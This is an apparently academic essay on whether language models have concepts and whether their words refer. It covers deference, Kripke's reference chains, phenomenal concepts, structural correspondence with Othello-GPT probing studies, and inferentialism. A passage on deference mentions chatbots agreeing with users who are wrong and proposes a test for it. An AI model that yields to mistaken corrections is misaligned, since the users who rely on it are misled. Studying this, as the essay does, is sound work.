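Laura and François Schroeter offer another explanation. If you think about Hesperus, the evening star, and then think about it again, you take for granted that it is the same star. The Babylonians could not do this when they compared the evening star with the morning star. The Schroeters suggest that we treat public words the way you treat your repeated thoughts about Hesperus. When Butlin learned of an architectural style called "prairie style", he took for granted that his new concept was about whatever the phrase referred to. A medical chatbot would likewise treat the word "shingles" as guaranteed to refer to the same disease as its own state for shingles, unless the patient was clearly using the word oddly.

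Fodor and Millikan think that we use other people much as we use scientific instruments. If I can't recognise a curlew's call but you always tell me when you hear one, I can keep track of curlews in my thoughts by relying on your hearing. A chatbot can't feel a headache, but it could have a state that becomes active when patients report headaches. Butlin isn't worried that patients are sometimes mistaken or lying, because people also make mistakes about what is around them.

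I think deference is the most promising explanation. A state that tracks headaches through patients' reports also tracks the reports, so we would still need a reason to say it is about the headaches rather than the reports. And treating a word as guaranteed to refer to the same thing seems too easy for a machine. A hospital database files every case of shingles under one label, but we wouldn't say it has the concept of shingles.

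### Deference or just giving way

Mark Greenberg complained in 2014 that philosophers had not made clear what deference is or how it fixes content. Butlin counts a system as deferring if it is disposed to change its use of a concept to keep up with how experts use it. Today's chatbots appear to meet this condition, since they usually apologise and change their wording when a user corrects them. But adjusting to correction isn't enough for deference, because a phone's keyboard also learns to stop changing your surname after you reject its suggestions a few times, and it isn't deferring to anyone.

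People defer selectively, and chatbots may not. Burge's patient accepts his doctor's correction, but he wouldn't believe a neighbour who told him that arthritis was a kind of bird. Chatbots have a reputation for agreeing with users who are wrong, and training on human approval may encourage this. A researcher could test a model by correcting its use of a hundred words, rightly in half the cases and wrongly in the rest. If the model accepted right and wrong corrections equally often, it would be deferring to the user rather than to experts.

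Deference also affects more than word choice. Once the patient accepts that arthritis occurs only in joints, he wonders what else could be hurting his thigh, and he may stop rubbing arthritis cream on it. A model that had only learned to avoid the word might still recommend the cream. We could test for this difference with a model trained on text from before 2006, when astronomers stopped counting Pluto as a planet. After telling it about the decision, we could check whether it also changed its answer about the number of planets.

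However, corrections seldom last. Koch points out in *Babbling Stochastic Parrots?* that most chatbots don't add users' messages to their training data, so anything they borrow from a conversation is confined to it. I doubt this matters much. A man who could form no new memories might need the same correction every morning, but his word "arthritis" would still mean arthritis. Deference in Butlin's sense requires only a disposition, so a model that could tell good corrections from bad ones and work out what followed from them would be deferring. Whether the model would recognise that it owed other speakers anything is a separate question.

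### Whether a model's words refer

Most of the recent debate is about the words in a model's output, not the model's concepts. One question is whether "Paris" refers to the city when ChatGPT outputs "Paris is the capital of France". Someone could answer yes and still doubt that ChatGPT has a concept of Paris.

The debate begins with Saul Kripke's account of names. Koch illustrates it with Martha, who has lived for years on a remote island and has never heard of Barack Obama. A conspiracy theorist tells her that Obama was not born in the United States, which is false and is the only thing she believes about him. But if she asks who Obama is, she is still asking about Obama. On Kripke's account, this is because a chain of speakers connects her to the people who first gave him the name. Kripke adds that each new speaker must intend to use the name as the previous one did. If you hear the name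 "Napoleon" and give it to your pet aardvark, you aren't referring to the emperor when you call the aardvark by that name.

Matthew Mandelkern and Tal Linzen argued in 2024 that a model can belong to such a chain because people have long used the words in its training text to refer to things. If Kripke's condition applies, they think the intention it requires must be very slight, such as a general intention to belong to a linguistic community. As Hattangadi and Schoubye (2025) report in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, Mandelkern and Linzen don't claim to show that models have even this intention, but they see no clear argument that models can't have it.

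Koch assumes that models have no intentions and argues that their words refer anyway. He thinks Kripke's condition is meant to keep new uses of a name consistent with old ones. People do this by forming an intention when they learn the name. Afterwards they use it more or less automatically, and it keeps its reference unless they decide to use it differently. A model's uses stay consistent because its training is designed to make it use words as people used them in the training text, and without intentions it can't decide to use a name differently.

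I'm not sure the design does everything Koch needs. If you tell a chatbot that Napoleon is your aardvark and ask what to feed him, it will recommend ants. This use of the name borrows its reference from your message, not from history books. Koch allows for borrowing within a conversation, but something still has to determine whether the model is continuing your use of the name or the historical one. It could be the surrounding text or something inside the model. If it is inside the model, we need to know more than how designers trained it.

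Millière and Buckner describe other proposals. Jessica Pepp argues that the intention is unnecessary because mechanical repetition can pass on a name's reference, and she appeals to cases in which people refer to something involuntarily. But if repetition is enough, it is hard to see why "red" in the parrot's squawk doesn't refer to the colour. Emma Borg thinks that a model's words have their standard meanings in the language, but that the model lacks the kind of meaning that conscious understanding requires.

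Harvey Lederman and Kyle Mahowald compare language models to photocopiers and other cultural technologies, whose output gets its meaning from what people wrote. They also raise a problem for their own view. Suppose a chatbot draws a castle out of keyboard characters, labels one of the towers "Grimhold", and uses this name when you ask about the drawing. Nobody in the training text used the name for that tower, so the model can't have inherited the reference. Lederman and Mahowald suggest that the model may have the intention needed to refer to the tower, if attributing beliefs and intentions to it best explains its behaviour. Pepp suggests that it may have a simpler ability to have a particular thing in mind.

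Koch has a more modest option for at least some cases. A model could introduce a name with a description, such as "the tallest tower in the drawing", and the name would then refer to whatever fits it. But this assumes that the words in the description already refer, and that the model can do what a person does when introducing a name. New names are therefore much better evidence about the model itself than old ones.

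Grindrod, in *Large language models and linguistic intentionality*, relies on Gareth Evans's distinction between producers and consumers of a name. Aristotle's friends were producers because they could recognise him and correct what people said about him. We are only consumers, because everything we know about him comes from others, but we still refer to him. Grindrod argues that a language model is a consumer of every name it uses. Evans thought that speakers must intend to take part in the practice of using a name, but Grindrod thinks the account doesn't need this requirement. He also applies Millikan's theory to words themselves. People keep using a word partly because it is useful to speakers and hearers, and a model reproduces the word because of that history. If an ant's trail in the sand happened to spell out "Nero played while Rome burned", the history of those words would not have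 caused the ant to make it.

Samuel Wheeler, in *Does ChatGPT refer with Names?*, denies that models belong to Kripke's chains. In his view, training uses people's writing only as data about sequences of words, much as someone could count how often "and" occurs in Kant's works without caring what Kant was talking about. But Wheeler thinks a model's output can be true or false, because its designers meant it to give true answers. When his thermostat displays 70.3°F, the display is correct, although the thermostat has no intentions. He also imagines that he and his son, who share a first name and an e-mail account, receive messages from their bank addressed to "Samuel". Each message refers to one of them, even if nobody at the bank was thinking of either.

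Wheeler's case against Koch depends partly on asking ChatGPT how it works, which is poor evidence because its fluent answers could come from its training text. His own proposal is more plausible, but I don't think it can replace the chains. The designers wanted true answers in general and may never have heard of most of the people the model mentions, so each name must still refer to a particular person because of how other people used it. Wheeler himself accepts that an accidental duplicate like Swamp LLM would not be giving true answers.

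### The argument that the words mean nothing

Hattangadi and Schoubye reject all these proposals. They imagine that Sita sees something stuck in a window, takes it for the flying animal, and says, "A bat is stuck in the window." Everyone else can see that it is a cricket bat and naturally assumes she is talking about that. Most people would still judge her statement false, so the word's meaning seems to depend on Sita's intention rather than on the most natural interpretation. Hattangadi and Schoubye argue that this is true of all words, because any string of sounds could belong to countless possible languages. Since a model has no such intentions, they conclude that its words mean nothing. On their view, if you ask a chatbot whether any mammals can fly and it answers that bats can, you supply the meaning yourself, as you would if you read the ant's trail.

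They don't require conscious intentions. It would be enough if Sita's concept of the animal led her to say "bat". They argue that nothing similar happens in a model, partly because it encodes "bat" as the same vector whether the text is about animals or cricket. But, as with "bank", the vector is the same only until the network takes the surrounding words into account. A model answering a question about flying mammals may therefore have an internal state that separates animals from sports equipment and leads it to output "bat". We would still need to show that the state is about bats, but the word's ambiguity is no longer an obstacle.

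Hattangadi and Schoubye also imagine a language with the same grammar and statistical patterns as English but completely different meanings. A model trained on it would have the same weights and output as one trained on English. They conclude that models aren't sensitive to whether their words make sense to anyone. However, Burge's two men also make the same sounds for the same internal reasons, and a social externalist still holds that they mean different things. So an externalist could accept that the two models are identical inside but say that only one is using English words.

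Even if Hattangadi and Schoubye are right that models lack the right intentions, we can't use that conclusion to show that models lack concepts. They base it largely on the claim that models can't acquire concepts from text, so the argument would be circular.

### What a printed book lacks

Suppose instead that Koch or Pepp is right, and "elm" refers to elms when a model outputs it. The word also refers to elms in a guide to British trees. The guide includes instructions for telling elms from beeches, which Putnam couldn't do, but Putnam had the concept of an elm and the guide doesn't. The word still refers to elms in a photocopy of the guide, and Hattangadi and Schoubye agree that such copies are meaningful, because a copier preserves what the author meant. So we can't infer that something has a concept just because its words refer.

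Unlike the guide, Putnam could use the word in his thinking. If he heard that a disease was killing elms, he might worry about the tree in his garden and ask a neighbour what kind it was. Simon Prosser points out how directly people learn from each other's words. If someone tells me that beeches are native to Britain, I can conclude that beeches have been there for thousands of years without first working out that the speaker uses "beech" for beeches. The guide can pass on the same information, but it doesn't draw conclusions from it.

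Social externalism helps to explain which concept a thinker has, but it assumes that there is a thinker. Burge's patient already had many beliefs about arthritis and was used to reasoning with them. Butlin claims that if a chatbot has concepts, other people's usage can determine what they are about, and he argues separately that a chatbot could have states of the right kind. A model that uses information about elms to answer new questions is already doing more than the guide, but we would have to judge that by how the model uses the word, whatever we thought about reference.

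### Colours and headaches

A medical chatbot might provide more information about headaches than most of its patients could, but it has never had a headache. Some philosophers think that never having had an experience leaves a different kind of ignorance from Putnam's. They believe in phenomenal concepts, which nobody can have without having had a certain kind of conscious experience. Frank Jackson's 1982 story about Mary makes this plausible. Mary is a scientist who has spent her whole life in a black-and-white room. She knows everything science can teach about colour, including the wavelengths of red light. When she leaves the room and sees a ripe tomato, she seems to learn what it is like to see red. If she gains a new concept then, she could not have got it from reading.

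Derek Ball replied in 2009 that there are no phenomenal concepts. Mary has read and talked about red things, and the meaning of her word "red" depends on other people's usage, just as the meaning of Putnam's "elm" does. By the standards of social externalism, she has the concept of red before she leaves her room. A defender of phenomenal concepts could answer that there are two concepts of red, and that Mary has only the one that doesn't require experience. But suppose Mary says in her room that seeing red is a conscious experience, and somebody outside says the same. They appear to agree. If there are two concepts, either they are thinking different thoughts, or the person outside has two concepts for the one word, or he too lacks the concept that requires experience. Ball finds all three possibilities hard to believe.

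I don't find it so hard to believe that the person outside has two concepts, since the Babylonians had two for Venus. Ball also has to explain what Mary learns from seeing the tomato. He could say that she already had the concept but understood it only partly, like the patient with arthritis, and that experience improves her grasp of it.

Butlin argues that a chatbot could understand the word "red" whether or not phenomenal concepts exist. Even if they do, Mary has another concept of red, which seems to be enough for understanding the sentence "Rashes are typically red". People who have been blind from birth learn from conversation that blood and ripe tomatoes are red, and they know that touching a shirt won't tell them its colour. Helen Keller, who was deaf and blind from infancy, took a degree and wrote books, and it would be very odd to say that she didn't know what "red" meant. (Researchers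 have measured how closely models' concepts of colours and other sensory qualities match ours.) Butlin makes a similar point about the body. When most people read the word "kick", brain areas that control the legs become active. But the athlete Zion Clark, who was born without legs, can certainly understand that Smith kicked the winning penalty.

These cases are less helpful for judging a model that has received only text. Like Harnad's blind man with his apples, Keller had other senses to build on, and Mary had seen black, white and grey. Their examples don't show that a system could do without experience altogether.

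Cameras remove only part of this difficulty. A model with a camera can pick out the ripe tomatoes in a photograph, which Keller could not have done. But Mary could have built a machine to sort tomatoes by colour without leaving her room, and she still wouldn't have known what it is like to see red. Anyone who thinks she lacked a concept for that reason should want evidence that the model has experiences, and sorting tomatoes correctly doesn't provide it.

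## Meaning from matching structure

In her black-and-white room, Mary could learn that orange looks more like red than like blue, and that purple comes between red and blue. With enough facts like these, she could draw a chart of how all the colours are related without having seen any of them. Some philosophers think that relations of this kind can give internal states their content. On their view, a system's states are about colours because the relations among the states mirror the relations among the colours, much as the distances between dots on a map mirror the distances between towns. If they are right, language models trained only on text might have states that are about things in the world, since people write a great deal about how things are related.

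### Preserving relations

Williams (2025), in *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?*, describes a structural correspondence as a mapping that preserves relations. Suppose *f* pairs each internal state with a thing, *R* is a relation between states, and *S* is a relation between things. Then *f* preserves the relation if, for any states *x* and *y*,

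*R*(*x*, *y*) if and only if *S*(*f*(*x*), *f*(*y*))

*R* and *S* needn't be alike. In a bar chart of rainfall, one bar is taller than another exactly when its month was wetter, although months have no height. In a neural network, researchers usually check whether the vectors for similar things lie close together.

Theorists disagree about how much structure has to match. According to *Predication as Structural Representation; Concepts as Information Compression-Decompression Hubs*, the psychologist C. R. Gallistel's 1990 definition requires every relation among the things represented to have a counterpart among the representations. This definition seems too strict, since a street map that left out the heights of the hills would not meet it.

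### Four colours on a square

Suppose a system has four states, one each for red, yellow, green and blue, arranged in that order around the corners of a square. The closer two states are, the more alike their colours are. If the sides of the square are 1 unit long, each state is 1 unit from its two neighbours and √2, or about 1.41, units from the state opposite. Suppose the labels are then removed, and someone tries to work out from the distances which state is for which colour.

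There are 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 24 ways to pair the states with the colours. Red can go at any of the four corners. Yellow must then go at one of the two corners next to it, which fixes the places of green and blue. So 4 × 2 = 8 pairings preserve all the distances, one for each symmetry of the square (four rotations, including the one that moves nothing, and four reflections). The distances rule out the other 16 pairings, which all put red next to green. But each corner is red in two of the eight remaining pairings, so the distances provide no information about which corner is red.

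Real colours are less regular than this. The most vivid yellow is much lighter than the most vivid blue, for example, and a system could use such differences to tell the corners apart. If the six distances between the four states were all different, only one pairing with the colours would preserve them.

However, the same distances might fit something other than colours. Four villages could lie in the same arrangement, with a kilometre for each unit. The states would then match the villages as well as they did the colours, so the relations among the states couldn't determine which they were about.

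The mathematician Max Newman raised a more general version of this problem in 1928. Bertrand Russell had argued that we can know only the structure of the external world. Newman replied that you can organise any collection of things to have a given structure, if it has the right number of members. For example, you could assign each of four coins a colour at random and call two coins "close" if their assigned colours look alike. The coins would then have the structure of the colours. So if Russell was right, it seemed, we could know hardly anything about the world except how many things it contained.

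*Newman's Objection is Dead; Long Live Newman's Objection!* distinguishes two readings of "knowledge of structure". On one, it is only knowledge of how many things there are. On the other, it is knowledge of how things are related but not of which things they are, which is far from trivial. Votsis, in *Is Structure Not Enough?*, also argues that Newman failed to show that claims about structure are uninformative. The square example supports both papers, because ruling out 16 of 24 pairings is informative.

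But a theory of content has to do more than Russell did, because it has to explain why a state is about red in particular. Knowing how things are related isn't enough for that if we don't know which things they are. The coins are easy to exclude because we made up the relation between them, whereas the distances between a network's states come from its own calculations. The villages are harder to exclude because the distances between them are as real as the similarities between colours.

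### Putting the match to use

Shea's remedy is to require that the system exploit the correspondence, so that its success at some task depends on the match. Williams illustrates this with rats. Each place cell in a rat's hippocampus becomes active when the rat is in a particular place. Cells for neighbouring places strongly excite each other, so the pattern of connections mirrors the layout of the places. In several models of how rats plan a route, activity spreads through these connections while the rat is standing still, which lets the rat find the shortest way to a goal. If the connections didn't match the layout, the rat would go the wrong way.

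A correspondence can fail Shea's requirement in two ways. Suppose the neurons in your brain differed slightly in colour, and their shades happened to match some relation among the things around you. The shades wouldn't represent that relation, because nothing in the brain responds to a neuron's colour. Or suppose the distances between a frog's brain states happened to match the distances between asteroids in a remote galaxy. The frog's brain might well respond to the distances between its own states, but they wouldn't represent the distances between the asteroids, because the asteroids have no effect on whether the frog catches flies.

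Shea's requirement also rules out the villages as what the states represent. If a robot uses its four states to choose paint, its success depends on the colours, not on the distances between the villages. The requirement can even settle which corner of the square stands for which colour, despite the square's symmetry, because a robot that treated the wrong corner as red would fetch the wrong tin.

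One might object that the matching structure now does little to determine what the states represent. The robot's use of its states determines which colours they stand for, and we know which of the rat's cells goes with which place because that place activates the cell. Artiga (2026) doubts that the notion of structural representation, on any interpretation, can play the role that recent theories give it. But the structure still seems to explain something that separate detectors would not. A rat with one detector for each place would know where it was, but it couldn't use the detectors alone to work out which way was shorter.

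### The board inside Othello-GPT

The best-studied example in a neural network is Othello-GPT, the network that learned to make legal moves in Othello. Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained one version on 20 million games of random legal moves and another on games from human championships. The network received each game as a list of squares, such as C5 and D6, and treated each square as one of 60 words. The list didn't show that C4 is next to B4, or give the colours of the discs, which determine which moves are legal. A player has to place a disc so that it traps a line of the opponent's discs between two of her own, and the trapped discs then change colour.

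Li and colleagues trained probes to predict from the network's activity whether each square was empty, black or white. Linear probes were wrong more than 20 per cent of the time, but more powerful probes, which were themselves small neural networks, were wrong as little as 1.7 per cent of the time. When the researchers applied the same kind of powerful probe to a network with random weights, it was wrong about 26 per cent of the time, so the low error rate must have depended on the network's training and not just on the power of the probes.

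Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) found in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* that the linear probes had been trained on the wrong distinction. The network distinguished the discs of the player about to move from the opponent's, whichever colour that player had. Linear probes trained on this distinction were right up to 99.6 per cent of the time.

To find out whether the network used this information, Li and colleagues altered its activity until the probe's output changed for a single square, for example from white to black. Then they compared the moves the network ranked highest with the legal moves on the altered board. Over 1,000 tests, the network's predictions averaged 2.68 errors for the altered board before the change and 0.12 after it. Another 1,000 tests used boards that no legal game could produce, so they could not have appeared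 in training. The average fell from 2.59 errors to 0.06. Nanda and colleagues did about as well with a much simpler change, adding a vector to the network's activity at each layer.

Beckmann and Queloz compare these findings to a story about a crow that listens to people playing Othello and calls out legal moves. Someone inspects its perch and finds two kinds of seeds laid out like the discs on the board. The natural conclusion would be that the crow was using the seeds to keep track of the game.

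Millière and Buckner regard Othello-GPT as a paradigm case of a system that exploits a structural correspondence. It has states that carry information about the squares and help it choose legal moves, but it is less clear that these states also mirror how the squares are related. When Li and colleagues plotted the probe's vectors for the squares and connected neighbouring squares, the result looked somewhat like a board. But even the network with random weights produced a jumbled version of the grid. The relations that matter may therefore be the effects that the states have on each other rather than the distances between them.

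Othello has the same problem as the square. At the start of a game, two white and two black discs occupy the centre of the board, with discs of the same colour diagonally opposite. Rotating the board by 180 degrees, or reflecting it in either diagonal, leaves this position unchanged and turns every legal game into another legal game. The pattern of legal play therefore can't determine which corner is A1. This does little harm, because the network also has to output the right labels, and the labels are only a convention anyway. The same pattern would also fit a game with the same rules played with lights on a wall, but most of us would be happy to call that Othello too. Othello may therefore be too easy a case, because a game, unlike a colour or a dog, consists largely of its structure.

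### A collection of local rules

In later work, Nanda and colleagues found that from about the middle of the game, the network often had the legal moves right in an earlier layer than the one at which the probes could read the whole internal board. They had expected it to work out the whole position first and then choose a move. Perhaps it used simpler methods when few squares were left. Changing the internal board late in the game still changed the network's moves, so it still made some use of the board.

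The network also seems to update its board using many small rules. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (Singh, Wen and colleagues, 2025) describes a unit that earlier researchers had found. It activates when someone has just played A4 and there are already discs on B4 and C4, and it then pushes the network towards treating B4, C4 and D4 as belonging to the player who just moved. This is often right, because the new disc may have trapped the others, but not always. The rule applies only to those squares, so the network needs other units for the same situation elsewhere on the board.

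Singh and colleagues searched for such rules automatically. In one layer, short rules about the board accounted for more than 70 per cent of the variation in the activity of 913 out of 2,048 units. They then switched off the units that responded to one of the patterns that make a given move legal. The probability of the move fell by an average of 5.7 percentage points when that pattern was on the board, and by 3.1 points when a different pattern made the move legal. So the rules affect the network's choices, but Singh and colleagues acknowledge that the network must also have mechanisms they haven't found.

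Millière and Buckner report that some researchers call this collection of local rules a "bag of heuristics". The network could still have an internal board, just as a map put together from the notes of fifty surveyors, each of whom knew one street, could still be a good map. But the local rules make it harder to say that the network grasps what it is for a line of discs to be trapped. A person who understands this for one row will understand it for the next, whereas Othello-GPT seems to have learned many of the cases separately.

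The results also seem to extend beyond one small network. In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) repeated the work with seven language models, including LLaMA-2 and Qwen2.5. They concluded that all seven learned the layout of the board and found that the models' features for it were very similar.

### Comparing models with people

The early work on ordinary language used small models, now mainly of historical interest. In 2021 Mostafa Abdou and colleagues gave BERT and two other models prompts that mentioned colours such as violet, turquoise and olive. They compared the distances between the resulting vectors with distances on a standard chart of how people perceive colour, and found a modest but statistically significant match. Wes Gurnee and Max Tegmark later found directions in larger models' activity that put events roughly in date order and landmarks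 roughly in their places on the globe.

Christiansen, Gammelgaard and Søgaard (2023), in *Large language models converge toward human-like concept organization*, compared 21 models' vectors for 20,000 common English words with vectors derived from the database WikiData, which place related entries close together. They used 16,000 of the words to find the best mapping from one set of vectors to the other, and tested it on the remaining 4,000. With the best model, the right entry was among the 50 nearest for more than 60 per cent of the test words. By chance, this would happen for 1.25 per cent (50 in 4,000). Larger models generally matched the database better. But people also compiled the database, so the study compared two records of what people have written down.

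In *Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations from language prediction*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested whether models could work out which concept a description was about. They showed the models one or more descriptions paired with the right words, then asked for the word that matched a new description, such as "moon" for "Earth's natural satellite". LLaMA3-70B, the main model they studied, got 79.5 per cent of the answers exactly right after one example and 89.5 per cent after 24.

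In another test, the researchers first gave the model an example that paired the description with a meaningless label, then asked it about the same description. When this was the only example, the model repeated the label. As they added correct examples about other things, it increasingly gave the proper word instead. This is hard to explain by copying alone, and suggests that the model was using information about other concepts to answer.

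Xu and colleagues also measured the distances between the model's vectors for all the concepts, and compared the pattern of distances after different numbers of examples with the pattern after 120. The match rose from 0.80 with one example to 0.97 with 24, where 1 would be perfect, so the arrangement of concepts was becoming stable. Other models with a similar arrangement tended to do better on tests of language and reasoning (a correlation of 0.83 across models). This doesn't show that the arrangement improved their scores, because larger models trained on more data may be more likely to have a similar arrangement and also do better on the tests.

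The arrangement also predicted what people find similar. On a standard list of word pairs, the correlation between the model's similarities and people's ratings was 0.78, compared with 0.46 for FastText, an older method that gives each word a single vector. In another test, people looked at pictures of three objects and picked the odd one out. The model's vectors predicted their choice 52.4 per cent of the time and FastText's 43.5 per cent, compared with a third for guessing. The model predicted these choices from text, even though people made them by looking at pictures.

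People's concepts also include how things feel and what we do with them. Another team, led by Qihui Xu, compared models with people on this in *Nature Human Behaviour* in 2025. The researchers had models rate more than 4,000 words that people had already rated on scales such as how emotionally arousing a thing is, how strongly we experience it by smell or touch, and how much we use our hands or feet with it. The models agreed with people most on scales unrelated to the senses or movement, less on sensory scales, and least on movement scales. Models that had also learned from images came closer to people on the visual scales. This is roughly what one would expect if writing preserved some relations among things better than others.

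The square shows a limitation of such comparisons. The researchers already know which vector belongs to which word, and they check whether the distances agree. If a system's states for red and green swapped places, every distance between the four states would stay the same, so the comparison would still show a perfect match. With hundreds of irregularly related concepts, such a swap would almost certainly show up, but the comparison still wouldn't show whether the vectors are about the things or about some other domain with the same structure. Mamak and Milkowski (2025), in *Meaning from matching*, reach a similar conclusion about representational similarity analysis, the usual name for comparing two systems by their patterns of distances. They argue that the method alone can't fully characterise how a system represents things, and they offer a framework for the limits on interpreting its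 results.

In *Symposium on Concepts at the Interface*, Shea asks whether a language model that has learned how similar colours are to one another could use this knowledge to run simulations, which would bring it closer to having a sensory representation of colour. A person can run such a simulation by imagining how a blue sofa would look against a green wall. Shea leaves open whether a model could do anything comparable.

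### Getting past the text

The most obvious rival domain for a language model is language itself. People mention turquoise in many of the same contexts as blue, so the statistics of colour words have roughly the structure of the colours. A model might exploit only the match between its states and those statistics, in which case its states would match the colours as a side effect. Williams argues that this could be true of every correspondence researchers have found in models trained on text. He sets out two conditions a correspondence must meet to make a state about the world.

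The first is that the model's processing must respond to the relation in question. Williams's main evidence comes from a 2024 study by Jack Merullo, Carsten Eickhoff and Ellie Pavlick of how models answer questions about capital cities. When a model answered that the capital of Poland was Warsaw, some layers seemed to add a particular vector to the one for Poland. When the researchers added the same vector while the model was processing other countries, it answered "Beijing" for China and "Mogadishu" for Somalia. The vector had no effect in 37 per cent of cases, but the successes suggest that the model sometimes relies on the same relation between country and capital for many countries. Williams adds that we would need separate evidence for each kind of relation, since a model that responds to this one might not respond to how close its colour vectors are to each other.

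The second condition is that the match with the world must help to explain the model's success. What counts as success depends on what training rewarded. Suppose Poland moved its capital to Kraków and few people noticed. A model that kept answering "Warsaw" would still predict text well, but its answer would be false. Like Coelho Mollo and Millière, Williams thinks post-training can give a model the task of answering truthfully. But even a model trained only to predict text might keep track of the real capitals, so knowing a model's task doesn't settle which structure it exploits.

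Williams therefore proposes an experiment. Researchers would adjust a model's vectors to match the real relation more closely, separately adjust them to match the statistics of the words more closely, and see which change improved its performance more. This works only where the real relation and the word statistics differ. For example, people probably mention Australia with Sydney more often than with Canberra, and Nigeria with Lagos more often than with Abuja. Better performance would mean giving higher probability to what people actually write if the model was trained only on prediction, or giving more true answers if its training rewarded accuracy.

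A 2023 experiment by Yida Chen and colleagues comes fairly close. They trained probes to read the latitude and longitude of cities from the activity of two models, DeBERTa-v2 and GPT-Neo. They then shifted the activity for a city such as Tokyo towards or away from the values that fitted its real location. Shifting it away made the models much worse at naming the city's country, while shifting it closer helped only slightly. This is good evidence that the models were using something connected with location. But both models had learned only to predict text, and the researchers scored them on whether their answers were true. They also didn't test the effect of changing the match with word statistics instead.

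For models with post-training, experiments also need to test a third structure, the way the people who rated the answers believe things are related. The atlas, the raters' beliefs and the statistics match for most countries, so an experiment would have to concentrate on the few where they differ.

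## Meaning from role in inference

A colour chart shows how alike red and green are, but it doesn't show that a cup can't be both colours all over. Every English speaker knows this, so anyone who thinks the cup is red all over has a reason to deny that it is green. Inferentialists hold that a concept gets its content from relations like this one, which together make up its inferential role. The inferential role of the concept red consists of which claims support the claim that something is red, which claims follow from it, and which ones it rules out.

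Brandom takes this idea from Sellars and uses it to explain what the trained parrot lacks. The parrot doesn't treat "That's red" as following from "That's scarlet", as implying "That's coloured", or as incompatible with "That's green".

### What follows from being red

A small part of the network around "red" looks like this:

scarlet → red → coloured

emerald → green → coloured

red ✕ green

An arrow leads from a claim to one that follows from it, and the cross marks two claims that can't both be true of the whole of one surface. To grasp "red", a system has to be able to reason with these relations. If you tell it that a cup is scarlet all over, it should accept that the cup is red and coloured, and reject that it is green. It should also recognise which inferences fail. A red cup need not be scarlet, and its colour doesn't settle whether it is full.

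Brandom regards this as know-how, so a child can have it without being able to state any rules. On his account, logical words let people say what they could already do. Someone who calls Leo a lion is already committed to Leo being a mammal, and the word "if" lets her say that if Leo is a lion, then Leo is a mammal.

It follows that nobody can have just one concept. Brandom compares grasping a single concept to "the sound of one hand clapping". A parrot that learned a hundred labels without connecting them would still have no concepts. Training it to add "That's coloured" whenever it squawked "That's red" would not help, because it would only have learned a longer response. It would also have to infer "coloured" from "green", and not call a thing red once it had accepted that the thing was green. Brandom requires mastery of at least some of a concept's connections, which leaves it unclear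 how many are enough.

### Inferences without hidden premises

Sellars thought that "It is raining, so the streets will be wet" could be a good inference as it stands. He rejected the view that such inferences are shortened arguments with an unstated premise. On that view, "The cup is red, so it is coloured" relies on the premise "Everything red is coloured". The inference is then good because of its logical form, and the meaning of "red" matters only to whether the premise is true. Brandom follows Sellars and calls inferences like the one about rain "material", meaning that they are good because of what their words mean and not because of their logical form. In two of his examples, someone who knows that Pittsburgh is west of Princeton concludes that Princeton is east of Pittsburgh, and someone who sees lightning expects thunder.

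Brandom also argues that we can define logical inferences in terms of material ones, but not the other way round. An inference is good because of its logical form if it is good and stays good however we replace its non-logical words. "It is raining, so the streets will be wet" fails this test because it becomes bad if we replace "streets" with "cellars". If we add the premise "If it is raining, the streets will be wet", the inference stays good however we replace the non-logical words. We can apply this test only if we can already tell good inferences from bad ones.

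There is also a danger of regress, which Lewis Carroll pointed out in a story about Achilles and a tortoise. If the step from "red" to "coloured" needs an extra premise, the step from the two premises to the conclusion might seem to need another. At some point a thinker has to draw a conclusion without adding a premise.

Material inferences usually allow exceptions. In *Do Large Language Models Advocate for Inferentialism?*, Yuzuki Arai and Sho Tsugawa give the example of someone who has twenty dollars and concludes that she can buy a twenty-dollar paperback. Her conclusion is sensible, but it would be a poor one if there were no bookshop nearby. Understanding such an inference includes knowing which circumstances would undermine it.

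Arai and Tsugawa argue that language models make material inferences too. A model learns to infer "This is a fruit" from "This is an apple" through texts in which people take that step for granted. Nobody programs in the step or the rules of logic that would justify it.

However, a model could pick up mere associations in the same way. "Salt" brings "pepper" to mind, but nothing about pepper follows from there being salt on the table. Sellars considered the view that all material inferences are only associations, disguised "with stolen 'therefores'". He rejected it for people, but a sceptic could still hold it about language models. One way to tell an inference from an association is to see what happens when the premise is denied. If you learn that the thing on the table isn't an apple, you lose your reason for thinking it is a fruit, whereas "There is no salt" may make you think of pepper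 just as readily as "There is salt".

### Getting into language and out again

Inferences lead only from claims to other claims, so Sellars adds two further kinds of move. When an observer sees a tomato and thinks "That's red", she enters language from perception. When she thinks "I'll stop at this light" and puts her foot on the brake, she leaves language for action. Both kinds of move help determine what she means.

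Brandom therefore makes the ability to respond to red things a crucial part of the content of "red". He still calls his account inferential because anybody who uses the concept endorses an inference from the circumstances in which it applies to the consequences of applying it. Other people can also draw ordinary inferences from an observer's response. If John is a reliable judge of colours in daylight, and he calls a tie green in daylight, you can conclude that the tie is green without having seen it.

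The parrot therefore has part of what the observer has. It can respond to a thing with the right word, but it can't infer anything from that word. A text-only model seems to be in the opposite position, since it readily infers "coloured" from "scarlet" but has never responded to anything scarlet. *Meaning and understanding in large language models* (2023) points out that even inferentialism requires some interaction with the world. When somebody points and says "This is a cat", the lesson connects the word to what the learner sees, whether we describe it as teaching her what the word refers to or a rule for its use.

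### What people infer and what they ought to infer

This approach has two main versions. In functional-role semantics, which Gilbert Harman and Ned Block developed, a concept's role is a pattern of causes and effects. The role of the concept red, for example, consists of which states tend to produce the thinker's state for red, and which other states and actions that state tends to produce. In Brandom's version, the role consists of what a thinker ought to infer, which may differ from what she does infer.

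Suppose a fair coin lands heads five times and a gambler concludes that tails is now more likely. On the causal version, this habit is part of the role that "likely" has in her thinking. On Brandom's version, she has the same concept as everybody else but is using it badly. Brandom must therefore explain what makes an inference correct, and he does so in terms of the commitments speakers undertake and hold each other to. The causal version is easier to apply to a machine, since researchers can observe and alter the causes.

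### Learning the roles from text

Piantadosi and Hill (2022), in *Meaning without reference in large language models*, argue that meaning comes from how a system's internal states relate to each other, and that language models probably capture important aspects of meaning in this way. On their view, we have to examine these states to determine whether a model has meanings, because we can't determine this from its architecture, training data or training objective.

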